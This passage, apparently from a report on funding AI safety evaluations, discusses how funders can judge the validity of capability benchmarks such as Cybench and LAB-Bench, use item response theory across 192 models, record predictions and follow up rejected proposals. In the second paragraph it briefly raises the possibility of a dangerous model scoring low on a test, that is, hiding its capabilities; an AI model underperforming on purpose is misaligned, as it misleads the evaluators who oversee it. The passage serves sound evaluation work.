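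Using a test doesn't prove that it is valid, and Coefficient Giving acknowledged the limits of both Cybench and LAB-Bench. Cybench tests skills that come before the most dangerous ones, but it doesn't test, for example, whether a model can discover the rare software flaws that elite attackers rely on. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already matched or beaten human experts in two of the five LAB-Bench categories it was tested on. A funder should also ask the testers what they would have done if the score had been much higher or lower. If they would have done the same thing, the test had little influence.

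To check validity, the funder can pay a separate team to look for ways a model could score high without the dangerous skill, and for reasons a dangerous model might score low. The funder can also check whether the test adds anything new. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed the results of 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. Three factors explained most of the differences between models: how strictly they refuse requests, how truthful they are, and how they handle harm that depends on context. If those factors almost completely predict a model's score on a new benchmark, the benchmark probably adds little to the existing eight.

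This method works less well for tests of rare and dangerous skills. Nearly all of the 192 models would presumably fail a test like Zero Energy, so there would be hardly any differences to analyse. Two tests can also give similar results for today's models and very different ones for a future model.

A funder can learn about its judgement by recording predictions. Before each award, staff could write down the chance that the team will finish on time, that a company or government institute will use the test within a year, and that the best model will score above 80% by then. De Zoete's surprise about Zero Energy would be more useful to other funders if it included a number. After 20 or 30 grants, the funder would know whether it regularly overestimates how long tests will last.

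Finally, the funder should follow up on the proposals it turned down, especially those that narrowly missed funding and the pilots it ended. A short email after 12 and 24 months would usually be enough to learn whether the team built the test and who uses it. If a rejected team found other money and built a widely used test, the reviewers probably underestimated the project, but the funder lost nothing and could spend its money on something else. Rejecting a good proposal is a more serious mistake when nobody else funds it and the threat still has no test two years later. Such a proposal won't appear in any list of published benchmarks, so the funder will find it only by checking its own rejections.
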